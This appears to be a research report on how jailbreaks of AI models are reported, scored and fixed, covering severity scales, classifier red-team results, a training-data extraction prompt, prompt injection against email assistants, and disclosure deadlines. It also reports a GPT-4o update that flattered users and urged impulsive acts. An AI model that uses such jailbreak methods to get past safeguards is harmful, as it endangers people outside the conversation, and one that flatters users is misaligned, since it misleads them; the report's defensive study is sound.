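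Developers can share reports among themselves through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe an information-sharing agreement that the Forum brokered among its members, and they ask the Forum to publish how much members use the agreement. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a report to one member reaches the others. According to the Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream*, experts review all such material before publication because some of it could help attackers. That risk would justify withholding prompts, but hardly the number of reports that members exchange.

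Some developers' contracts make it harder for researchers to pass reports on to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether the confidentiality agreements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's private bounty programmes let participants tell another developer about a jailbreak that also works on its model. By contrast, Anthropic's open channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 expressly allows researchers to report the same method to other companies.

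Jailbreaks can also be announced or withheld outside these channels. Shortly after Fable 5's release in June 2026, the pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" it by getting around its safety layer, SecurityWeek reported. At the end of that month, Anthropic wrote that the jailbreaks reported so far were minor and that nobody had found a universal one. According to an unconfirmed report in July, Pliny was withholding a jailbreak that worked on all the major models. It is unclear whether any developer has seen it, or what followed.

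If such a jailbreak exists, keeping it secret stops others from copying it but leaves every affected model vulnerable to anyone who finds it independently. Secrecy also prevents developers from checking the claim and the public from knowing whether it is a serious warning or a boast. A coordinator could test the prompt and confirm how many models it affects without publishing it.

### Why software severity scores fit badly

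A body that receives many reports has to decide which to deal with first. Software companies commonly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. The score reflects how easily someone can exploit the flaw and how much damage this would do to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system.

The leaked password file would score highly on CVSS because anyone could fetch it and the leak destroyed confidentiality. A jailbreak that produces weapons instructions doesn't harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, so its CVSS base score would be zero, even though the instructions could endanger people outside the conversation.

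0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for generative AI, built its own scoring system for this reason. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* explains that the system rates jailbreak methods by severity, flexibility and real-world impact. But a score helps companies compare reports only if they all use it, and by mid-2026 the industry had not agreed on one.

### The draft scale for cyber jailbreaks

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Fable 5 after a disputed jailbreak report. Anthropic and officials had no common way to describe how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic then announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations a less restricted model for defensive security work. A fuller draft followed within days. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need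 a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the proposal as explicitly modelled on CVSS, though its criteria are different.

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The grader scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the results.

| Criterion | What scores low | What scores high |
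|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output speeds up even experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of target or attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public or very easy to find |

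If a jailbreak gives no capability gain, as when it helps find a bug that ordinary scanners already detect, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, however easily it worked. A private method that takes a lot of work but gives experts new abilities across many kinds of attack would score high on the first two criteria and low on the others.

The total score sets a minimum level. Graders may not lower it, but they may raise it, for instance if no quick mitigation exists or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another unfixed flaw. This stops a developer from calculating a high total and then justifying a lower level, although the developer still chooses the scores that make up the total.

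The discoverability criterion could encourage researchers to publish jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores zero on it if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, and gets the full score once it is public. This is a reasonable way to describe the immediate danger, but a researcher who stays quiet may get a lower rating, and perhaps a slower response, than one who publishes. The criterion also relies heavily on secrecy, which has proved unreliable for software flaws. A grader could partly correct for this by raising the final level.

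The scale also has no separate criterion for the number of developers affected. Breadth refers to the range of attacks that a jailbreak makes possible, so a method that breaks one model could score the same as one that breaks five. Capability gain could even be scored lower when a jailbreak works on several models, because the draft compares the jailbroken model with tools that attackers can already use, including other models. If the affected models are equally capable, each developer might argue that attackers gain little from its own model because they can use a competitor's. The standard would need to rule out that argument, for example by requiring a single score for all affected models.

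Anthropic has invited criticism of the draft, which covers only cyber-security. Under the proposal, Anthropic would respond faster to more severe cases. For the worst, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using against power grids or banks, it would start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

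In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released the first version of a framework for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that it considers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble criteria in Anthropic's draft. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the framework measures attempts to get past a model's cyber-security safeguards. A jailbreak for chemical or biological weapons would need a different scale.

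### Who applies the scale

Even with a shared scale, developers would still grade reports about their own products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to grade leniently, because they advertise how well their models resist attack. In Gleave's experience, developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity and decide themselves when to update safeguards. Gleave is a party to those disputes, and a developer may have evidence about real misuse that an outside tester lacks.

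Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from acknowledging reports, since a written record could later help someone prove negligence. This is plausible, but they don't show that it explains why any particular developer failed to acknowledge a report. Fear of lawsuits could also encourage developers to respond, because a company that ignored a clear warning might look worse in court than one that recorded it and acted.

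One proposed remedy for developers underrating the severity of reports is to publish the scoring rules in enough detail for a specialist to apply them, and to let researchers appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert, but its leadership would have to sign off on the decision. Public statistics would include the number of such decisions, which would make repeated underrating visible.

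The longer-term proposal is for an independent clearinghouse to grade reports. It would notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, set a limited period of secrecy, and publish how long each developer took to fix its models. It would also pay researchers from a fund supplied by the developers. Unlike FLARE-AI, it would check the identity of everyone who submitted a report. The federal directive on disclosure forbids agencies to require researchers to identify themselves. The clearinghouse could also accept anonymous reports, but limit payment and access to other people's findings to researchers whose identities it had checked.

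### The risks of a central body

A collection of working jailbreaks would attract attackers. The *FLARE-AI* team acknowledge this danger, and part of their response is to store no reports centrally. But the recipients do store them, so every extra recipient is another place from which a jailbreak could leak. A service that only forwards reports can delete them, but the proposed clearinghouse would have to keep material to grade it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want it to host shared data for training safeguard classifiers. It would therefore need the security of an organisation that holds dangerous secrets.

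Developers would also have to trust that rivals would not use a shared report for commercial advantage. A company that had fixed its model could benefit if the public learned that a competitor's was still vulnerable. Software vendors face the same temptation and have worked through CERT/CC for decades, so rivalry does not make coordination impossible. The Forum's agreement suggests that AI developers accept coordination in principle, but a body run by its members may not reassure outside researchers. They would want to know that it could publish findings that embarrassed those members.

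Low-quality reports are harder to deal with, because a form that makes good reports easier to send also makes bad ones easier to send. On CISA's shared platform, only about 15% of submissions were valid in 2023. If AI reports were valid at the same rate and 100 researchers each sent a report to ten developers, those developers would make 1,000 checks, 850 of them on invalid reports. A central triage team could check the 100 reports once and forward about 15. Each check would take more work, since the team would need to try the prompt on several models.

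FLARE-AI's structured questions might raise the share of useful reports, but nobody has measured this. If they don't, the team's solution to the storage problem, a service that forwards reports without examining them, would worsen the workload problem because every recipient would have to repeat the triage. This would be hardest on smaller developers, which have fewer people to read reports and which the team expects to have more trouble connecting their systems to machine-readable reports.

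A central team that checked reports would have to keep the dangerous prompts at least until it finished checking them. It would also need accounts on every developer's service and permission to run jailbreaks there repeatedly. Developers would have to exempt its accounts from suspension, as Longpre and colleagues have asked them to for individual researchers.

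## How a model update differs from a software patch

The web-server patch changed a known piece of code, and one request was enough to test it. The programmer could also read the new lines and explain why no other address would lead outside the public folder.

A developer that receives a working jailbreak has no faulty piece of code to correct, because the model's refusals come from training. It can train the model further or change the filters, instructions and permissions around it. Most of these changes only mitigate the problem, and several make the product worse for legitimate users.

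### A security bug fixed in 14 hours

AI developers also run ordinary software, and they can patch it quickly. On 25 July 2026, researchers at the security start-up Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's private code through the company's public help forum, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. They reported the flaws to OpenAI and published an account on 18 September. NDTV Profit reports that the work was part of OpenAI's bug bounty programme. OpenAI confirmed it had fixed the flaw within about 14 hours of hearing about it, and it paid the researchers $6,500, according to CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems*.

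The fix concerned sign-in tokens, which keep a user logged in. Tokens issued for the forum had also given access to other OpenAI services. OpenAI told reporters that it had "narrowed the permissions on Community sign-in tokens" and cancelled the affected ones. An engineer could check the change by trying a forum token on an employee's account. If the token failed once, it would fail every time, because the rule doesn't vary between attempts.

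The 14 hours cover only the part of the problem that OpenAI controlled. Discourse, whose software runs the forum, had to fix its own side, and Hacktron says many other companies' products contain the same underlying flaw. But each of those companies can look for a known piece of code and replace it.

### What a developer can do about a model flaw

The table lists seven possible responses. Developers seldom publish how long these take, so most of the times are rough estimates. The times for changing instructions and rolling back are based on what OpenAI did in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users.

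| Response | Speed | What it covers | Side effects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block known prompts | Minutes to hours | The reported wording and close copies | Few, if the rule is narrow | Delete the rule |
| Change the system instructions | Hours | Every conversation, but the model may not comply | Tone and unrelated answers may change | Restore the old text |
| Retrain a safeguard classifier | Hours to weeks | The reported method and many variants | More false refusals, higher running costs | Restore the old classifier |
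| Fine-tune the model | Weeks or longer | Potentially the behaviour in general | Unrelated answers may get worse | Restore the old weights |
| Remove a tool or permission | Hours | Every attack that depends on it | All users lose the function | Give it back |
| Roll back to an earlier version | About a day | Only flaws that the newer version introduced | Improvements disappear and old flaws return | Release the newer version again |
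| Withdraw the model | Hours | Every flaw, on the developer's own service | All users lose the model | Reopen access |

Suppose the researcher with 200 prompts reports the one that worked. A rule that blocks her exact wording would stop people who copy it from social media, but she could probably get around it by rephrasing. A broader rule would catch more rephrasings but also block more harmless messages.

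Removing a permission is the closest equivalent to the Hacktron fix. Once an email assistant needs the user's approval to send anything, hidden text may still fool the model, but the model can no longer forward the inbox by itself. This works however the attacker words the text, though some users will approve messages without reading them. It doesn't help against a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions, because the instructions themselves are harmful and the model can write them without any tool.

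Withdrawing the model is the bluntest response and cuts off everyone who was using it harmlessly, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A developer can combine responses, for example by blocking a prompt on the day it receives the report and retraining a classifier over the following weeks.

### The 2023 extraction of ChatGPT's training data

Blocking a prompt may leave the flaw in place, as an early disclosure to OpenAI shows. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes a prompt that made ChatGPT output passages memorised from its training data, including people's contact details. The researchers found the prompt on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later.

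The researchers distinguished the exploit from the vulnerability. The exploit was their prompt, which OpenAI could stop with a filter or by training the model to refuse it. The vulnerability was that the model had memorised the text. Blocking the prompt would leave the text in the weights, where somebody else might extract it another way. To remove it, OpenAI might have to train a new model on different data.

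Researchers found that ChatGPT's additional training had hidden memorised text from standard extraction tests. These tests extracted almost none from ChatGPT, although they worked on models without that training. A new prompt did extract the text. A developer that blocked this prompt and repeated the standard tests would have seen a reassuring result while the memorised text was still in the model.

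The case went well by the standards of coordinated disclosure. OpenAI had 90 days' notice, and the researchers kept to the date. The notice gave the company time to block an exploit, but not necessarily to fix the vulnerability.

### How much a developer can learn from one report

Retraining a safeguard classifier covers more attacks than banning a list of prompts, because the classifier can learn to recognise a method. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much protection a single example would give, using six jailbreak methods on GPT-4o and two smaller models with downloadable weights. A classifier screened the prompts before they reached each model.

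The experiment had four steps:

1. The defenders received one successful example of each jailbreak method.
2. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations per method, using the same trick for different forbidden requests.
3. The researchers retrained the classifier on these imitations and on harmless prompts.
4. They attacked the system again, using both the original methods and altered versions that the classifier had not seen.

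On average, retraining cut the success rate by 99.6% for the original methods and 93.6% for the altered versions. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. The average success rate across both sets of attacks was 12% without them and about 1.3% with the full number. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly.

Peng and colleagues also tried simpler defences. Text patterns that match suspicious wording cut the success rate of the original attacks more than 15-fold after one example, but worked much less well than retraining when the attacks were altered. Another defence added protective text to each user's prompt, which resembles changing the system instructions. Extra imitations of the attacks improved it little, and its final attack success rate was higher than the retrained classifier's.

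These results support sending developers the working prompt instead of a summary, since one example could help block a whole family of attacks. However, the results come from 2024 models, and the researchers had prepared the altered attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker would see whether the new defence worked and adapt. Peng and colleagues warn that people who know how the defence works might design attacks around it.

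Rapid response also lets some attacks succeed before the developer reacts. Peng and colleagues think it suits harms that require long use of a jailbroken model, because the developer has time to notice. It may be inadequate when a single answer can cause serious damage.

### How classifiers fared against people trying to break them

Anthropic has tested its safeguard classifiers against large groups of paid and volunteer attackers. To train the classifiers, the company writes a list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content, which it calls a constitution. A language model then produces examples of each kind, including translations and imitation jailbreaks. If a new danger appears, the company can change the list and generate new training examples.

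In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype and estimated that 183 took an active part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for making the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had submitted a jailbreak that answered all ten in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a commercial product.

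Anthropic then built a more practical version. Its summary of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% with them. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The model cost 23.7% more to run with the classifiers.

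These figures came from automated attacks. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a protected model to the public, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. Nobody got past all eight test questions in the first five days. Four participants did on the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The demonstration was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automated grader scored each answer immediately, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged, though in normal service it could have updated them when attacks appeared. Even so, the system looked strong for five days and failed on the sixth, so a few days without a successful attack are poor evidence that a fix works.

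One apparent universal jailbreak of the earlier prototype turned out to be a software bug. The system kept sending text, up to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), after the classifier had flagged it. Engineers could fix that like any other bug, but getting the classifier to recognise an attack it had missed would take more training.

In some cases, retraining the same classifier wasn't enough. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe two kinds of attack that got past the earlier design, which judged the user's message and the model's reply separately. They replaced it with an "exchange classifier" that reads the two together. To reduce computation, they later used a lightweight detector to screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

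The table compares the four systems tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Running cost (earlier design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
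| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The production version appears to be the hardest to break, but that result rests on a single finding. If the attempts were independent, one finding in 198,000 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the rate measured for the earlier design. The large fall in running costs is much more certain.

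The testers in the main programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts working outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Everyone who wrote the paper works at Anthropic, so it is to their credit that they reported this. The difference in results also means that the number of flaws found depends on who does the testing, which makes it hard to compare fixes.

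### Why most blocked requests may be harmless

A classifier can catch nearly every attack and still be wrong most of the times it blocks something, because harmless requests greatly outnumber attacks. Suppose a service receives 1,000 attacks and 10 million harmless requests. If its classifier catches 990 of the attacks and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless requests, it blocks 50,000 harmless requests, and about 98% of its blocks are mistakes.

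- False refusals: 0.005 × 10,000,000 = 50,000
- All blocked requests: 50,000 + 990 = 50,990
- Share of blocked requests that are attacks: 990 ÷ 50,990 ≈ 2%

If the classifier instead wrongly blocked only 0.05% of harmless requests, about the share of all traffic that Anthropic's production version refused, there would be 5,000 false refusals. That would be a great improvement, but about five in six blocked requests would still be harmless.

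Sharma and colleagues report that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions. A classifier trained to stop chemical-weapons questions may therefore hardly affect most users while repeatedly obstructing a chemistry student. In the first example, a developer that suspended an account after one blocked request would be suspending a harmless user about 98% of the time.

A developer that retrains a classifier after a jailbreak report has to decide how many harmless requests it is willing to refuse in order to stop more attacks. A web-server firm faces no such trade-off when it patches a flaw that exposes files outside the public folder. No customer needs those files, so the patch can block every request for them without inconveniencing anyone.

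### How to tell whether a fix has worked

After a developer patches a web server, one failed attempt to exploit the bug is good evidence that it is gone. After a model update, a jailbreak prompt might fail once by chance, so the developer has to try it many times.

As an illustration, suppose an analyst tries the reported prompt 300 times after the fix and it never works. By the formula for repeated attempts, the highest success rate *p* that the test fails to rule out with 95% confidence is given by:

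(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

The prompt might therefore still work in up to about one in 100 attempts. To lower that limit to one in 1,000, the analyst would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. These attempts would test only the reported prompt, not other wordings an attacker might try.

The developer also has to decide what success rate is low enough. On a sample of prompts from their testing programme, Sharma and colleagues measured a success rate of 14% for a model with ordinary safety training and 0.5% once they added both the input and the output classifier. That is a 28-fold reduction. But suppose, again as an illustration, that an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 0.5% chance of success. By the same formula, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

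1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

The real chance could be lower if the developer suspends the account first or if the attempts are not independent.

A single answer may be of little use to an attacker. Sharma and colleagues consider a technical process with many steps, each requiring a detailed answer. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is only about 0.6%. Their illustration assumes that the attacker can't recognise a poor answer and try again.

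An attack success rate of 0.5% could count as remediation for one flaw and only as mitigation for another. Few people would worry if a chatbot could be made to swear once in 200 attempts. But if one answer would be enough to cause serious harm, the same rate leaves a danger the developer still has to deal with.

### What else changes when the model changes

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected examples. It can make the model handle a whole type of request differently, even when the wording is new. But it changes weights that also produce all the model's other answers, so it can alter behaviour that nobody reported or meant to change.

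OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that went wrong in this way. The company trains its models partly by scoring sample answers and making the higher-scoring ones more likely. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. Each change had seemed beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the score that had limited flattery. The updated model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

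OpenAI's pre-release tests had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve the release measured flattery. The company released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system instructions, which it says reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had the faulty model for about four days, and OpenAI needed roughly half that time to recognise the problem.

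OpenAI's rollback of the GPT-4o update worked because the update had introduced the fault and OpenAI still had a better version to restore. A rollback can't remove a jailbreak that has worked since a model's first release, because every earlier version has the same flaw. The GPT-4o update was also meant to improve the product rather than fix a reported flaw, so it doesn't show how often safety fixes go wrong.

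Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured regressions in which the old version of a model answers a question correctly and the new one gets it wrong. They compared pairs of old and new models with downloadable weights, mostly successive versions from the same family. On one programming test, the old version solved 43 to 125 problems, depending on the pair, and the new version failed 10 to 17 of them. On another, the old version solved 121 to 296 problems, and the new version failed 17 to 40 of them.

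A new version of a model can get questions wrong that the old version got right, even if it scores better overall. Sheng and Lu looked for signs that would identify these questions, such as low confidence in the new answer, but no single sign worked best for every task and update. The models they tested were small, the updates were whole new versions and the tests measured correctness, so a narrow safety fix to a large commercial model might cause fewer of these errors. But a developer can't tell from a good average score whether a jailbreak it blocked last year still fails. To find out, it has to rerun the attacks from old reports after each update, as Cattell and colleagues suggested.

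Studies differ on how much refusal behaviour changes between model releases. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight model releases and found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found more stability within model families. Between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate on a test about hateful language rose from 6.62% to 8.61%, and unsafe answers stayed below 0.12%.

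These findings can both be true, since the studies used different models and tests. A fall in refusals doesn't necessarily mean a loss of safety, because the newer model may be refusing fewer harmless requests. The overall refusal rate is also little help in judging whether a reported jailbreak still works, because it can stay the same while one prompt stops working and another starts.

### Software patches have some of the same problems

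Software engineers might object that real patches are often messier than the web-server example. In December 2021, the first patch for Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging component, was incomplete in some configurations, and its maintainers had to release another within days. Spectre still has no general patch. Software updates also break working features, which is one reason operators delay installing them.

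Software patches, like model updates, can be incomplete, have side effects and be delayed. In these respects, the two differ in degree. A change to a model's weights can affect almost anything the model does, but a change to a shared software component can also cause problems in many products.

With current methods, explaining why a fix works is different in kind for a large model than for ordinary software. When a software patch proves incomplete, a programmer can usually find the route it left open and close it. Nobody can yet work out from a large model's weights how it will answer every untried prompt, so the developer has to rely on testing a sample of prompts. Large programs are also too complicated for anyone to understand completely, but a programmer usually needs to understand only the part that the patch affects.

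Classifiers also differ from patches because they involve a trade-off between missed attacks and false refusals. Security teams already manage this trade-off in spam filters and fraud detection. They choose a threshold, measure both types of error and adjust the system as attackers change their methods, without expecting any one adjustment to solve the problem permanently. A report of a way past a safeguard classifier is more like a report of a way past a spam filter than a report of a leaked password file, so the developer should expect to deal with the same problem again.

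### Hosted models and released weights

Most of the models discussed so far are hosted, meaning they run on computers the developer controls or has arranged for. When OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o, users didn't have to install anything. This is an advantage over most software, which each operator has to update. The developer still has to apply the fix everywhere it offers the model, including cloud services and any older versions it keeps available for business customers.

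Central control also lets a developer change a model without telling anyone. OpenAI didn't announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It has since admitted that its release notes said too little and promised to announce even subtle changes.

Unannounced changes are a particular problem for outside researchers. If a jailbreak works on Monday and fails on Tuesday, the developer may have changed the model, a classifier or the system instructions, or the model's output may just have varied by chance. The researcher usually can't retest Monday's version to find out, whereas someone studying ordinary software can often keep the old version and compare it with the new one.

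When a developer releases a model's weights, a researcher can download and keep that exact version, but the developer can't alter her copy, put classifiers around it or take it back. The developer can stop offering the model or publish a fine-tuned replacement, but neither changes the copies people already have.

Old copies of ordinary software are as hard to recall as old copies of a downloaded model. But the operator of an unpatched web server has a good reason to update it, because the passwords at risk belong to the operator's own customers. A company that uses a downloaded model in its email assistant has a similar reason to install a version that resists hidden instructions.

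Unlike a software operator who wants to be protected, someone running a released model to get weapons instructions has a reason to refuse an update, because it would remove the jailbreak that makes the old model useful to them. Faster or more reliable fixes would not change this, so released weights differ in kind from such software when the person running the model is the one misusing it.

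## Whether a deadline can apply to a model fix

Suppose a researcher with a working jailbreak tells the developer that she will publish in 90 days. For an ordinary software bug, that would give the vendor time to write a patch and customers time to install it. A language-model developer might block her prompt within hours but still be unable to show after 90 days that every form of the jailbreak has stopped working, so she needs a publication date that doesn't depend on that proof.

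### The time to fix and the time to publish

People use "deadline" for two limits. A fix deadline limits how long a vendor or operator may leave a flaw open, and somebody has to enforce it. The federal limits on installing security updates are an example. A publication deadline limits how long a researcher waits before disclosing a flaw, and she can keep to it without anyone's help. Legal duties to notify a regulator, such as the EU's, are separate from both.

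Until November 2026, the best-known deadline in software security allowed time both for the vendor to release a patch and for users to install it. It was set by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. Under the team's *90+30 policy*, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor released one on day 47, the team gave users 30 days to install it and published the details on day 77. If the vendor had no patch by day 90, the team published that day, although it could grant 14 more days to a vendor that was about to finish.

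Under that policy, somebody had to decide whether the vendor had fixed the bug, which was often hard even for software, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Project Zero sometimes argued with a vendor over a single report, especially about code that the vendor didn't ship directly to users. Hosted language models have the same problem, since outsiders can't inspect what the developer changed.

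Project Zero now publishes 90 days after reporting a bug, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. It still tracks fixes and tells the public if a bug remains unfixed. This is a useful precedent for model flaws because a researcher can set a publication date without first settling what counts as a fix.

### Where 45 and 90 days come from

CERT was giving vendors 45 days by 2001. Project Zero's researchers had let vendors choose the date for more than a decade, and they grew frustrated because many fixes took over six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). They set a deadline of 90 days, which they considered "ambitious, fair, and realistically achievable". The Zero Day Initiative, another large programme, used to allow 180 days.

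These periods are compromises and aren't based on the work a particular bug requires. A single period works for software because most fixes fit inside it. Of the 1,927 vulnerabilities that Project Zero counted between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the 14-day grace period. The team published the other 60 without a patch. Vendors therefore fixed about 80% of the bugs still open on day 90 within the next two weeks, which suggests that many vendors planned their work around the deadline.

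AI developers publish too little about how long their fixes take for anyone to base a deadline for model flaws on those times. In 2023, researchers who had extracted training data from ChatGPT followed software practice and gave OpenAI 90 days before publishing.

### Whether publication speeds up fixes

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, compares how quickly vendors released patches with and without public disclosure, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website. Disclosure raised the "instantaneous probability" of a patch nearly two and a half times. This is the chance that a vendor releases a patch at a given moment if it hasn't already.

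Suppose a vendor has a 2% chance of patching a secret bug on any given day. Half of such bugs would be patched within about five weeks. If publication raised the daily chance to nearly 5%, half would be patched within about two weeks.

In an earlier conference version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) estimated that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. They also found that vendors responded more slowly to bugs that CERT/CC did not handle. A coordinator may therefore speed up fixes not only by threatening to publish but also by communicating well with vendors.

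The data cover 2001 to 2003. A statistics blog, The Shape of Code (2016), plotted how long bugs in the data stayed unpatched and questioned the popular belief that publicity hurries vendors. A simple plot doesn't allow for differences between published and secret bugs, such as severity, so the estimates by Arora and colleagues deserve more weight. But Arora and colleagues measured what happened after publication, not the effect of a threat to publish.

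Project Zero's record is closer to a test of the threat of publication, since vendors knew the publication date in advance. The team compared bugs in the same product over seven years and reports that one vendor's responses became 40% faster. But Project Zero is judging its own policy, and the vendor may have improved for other reasons.

Publishing a working exploit may not add any pressure on a company to fix the flaw. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited and found that releasing exploit code before a patch gave criminals a head start without making companies treat the problem as more urgent (Help Net Security, *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*). The study covered only exploited vulnerabilities, so the result may not hold for vulnerabilities in general. But it suggests that a researcher can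 withhold a working jailbreak prompt without losing much influence over the developer.

### The software deadline is getting shorter

Project Zero will cut its 90-day disclosure deadline to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic announced a faster change on 16 November 2026, covering bugs that Claude models find in other people's software. The table compares the new periods with those in the March 2026 version of Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

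| | March 2026 policy | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| High- and critical-severity bugs | 90 days | 30 days |
| Other bugs | 90 days | 45 days |
| Bugs that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |
| Wait before involving a coordinator if nobody replies | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait after a patch before publishing full details | 45 days | 30 days |

Both companies say that AI has made secrecy less useful, because if one model can find a bug, somebody else running a different model is increasingly likely to find it too. Project Zero adds that attackers can now work out a bug from its patch almost immediately. It also finds several bugs a week in products where it used to find a few a year, which leaves no time to negotiate over each one.

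The worry about independent discovery probably applies to jailbreaks too, since attackers can use automated tools to search for them. The argument about patches applies less, because attackers get no new code to study when a developer retrains a classifier on its own servers. Users of a hosted model also don't need a month to install the fix.

Shortening a deadline doesn't give maintainers more time to work on fixes. Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026, and knew of patches for 629, about 12%. Many of the reports were probably recent, and more than half had gone to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first. By contrast, Project Zero engineer Natalie Silvanovich says in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that volunteer projects fixed every bug her team reported in 2026 within 30 days, except one that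 took 31. Checking reports carefully and keeping their number manageable may matter as much as the deadline.

Anthropic has also been flexible about its own deadlines. In June 2026 the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day deadline without publication. In November Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days for overdue serious bugs. Its new policy lets it negotiate a timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. Developers could reasonably ask for similar treatment when fixing a flaw requires retraining the model.

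None of this commits Anthropic to a deadline when an outsider reports a flaw in Claude. Under the terms of its HackerOne bounty, Anthropic supports publication in principle but asks researchers not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists until it gives them written permission. OpenAI is more consistent, since it doesn't set other companies a fixed deadline either. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves timelines "open-ended by default", though the company reserves the right to publish in the public interest.

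### The argument for a deadline on model flaws

The case for a publication deadline rests on four premises:

1. The developer can fix the flaw in the time allowed.
2. Delay harms users or other people.
3. The prospect of publication makes the developer act sooner.
4. Publication does less harm than further delay.

Suppose a hosted chatbot has two flaws. One is a universal jailbreak that makes it produce weapons instructions. The other is that, in long conversations, it sometimes encourages users with depression to stop taking their medication.

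The developer can probably mitigate the jailbreak by a deadline, but it can't promise that no variant will work. The harmful advice may be harder to fix, because the developer can't detect it by looking for a distinctive prompt. New system instructions might reduce it quickly, but a broader correction could require fine-tuning the model. A deadline can therefore apply to a first response to either flaw, but not to a complete fix.

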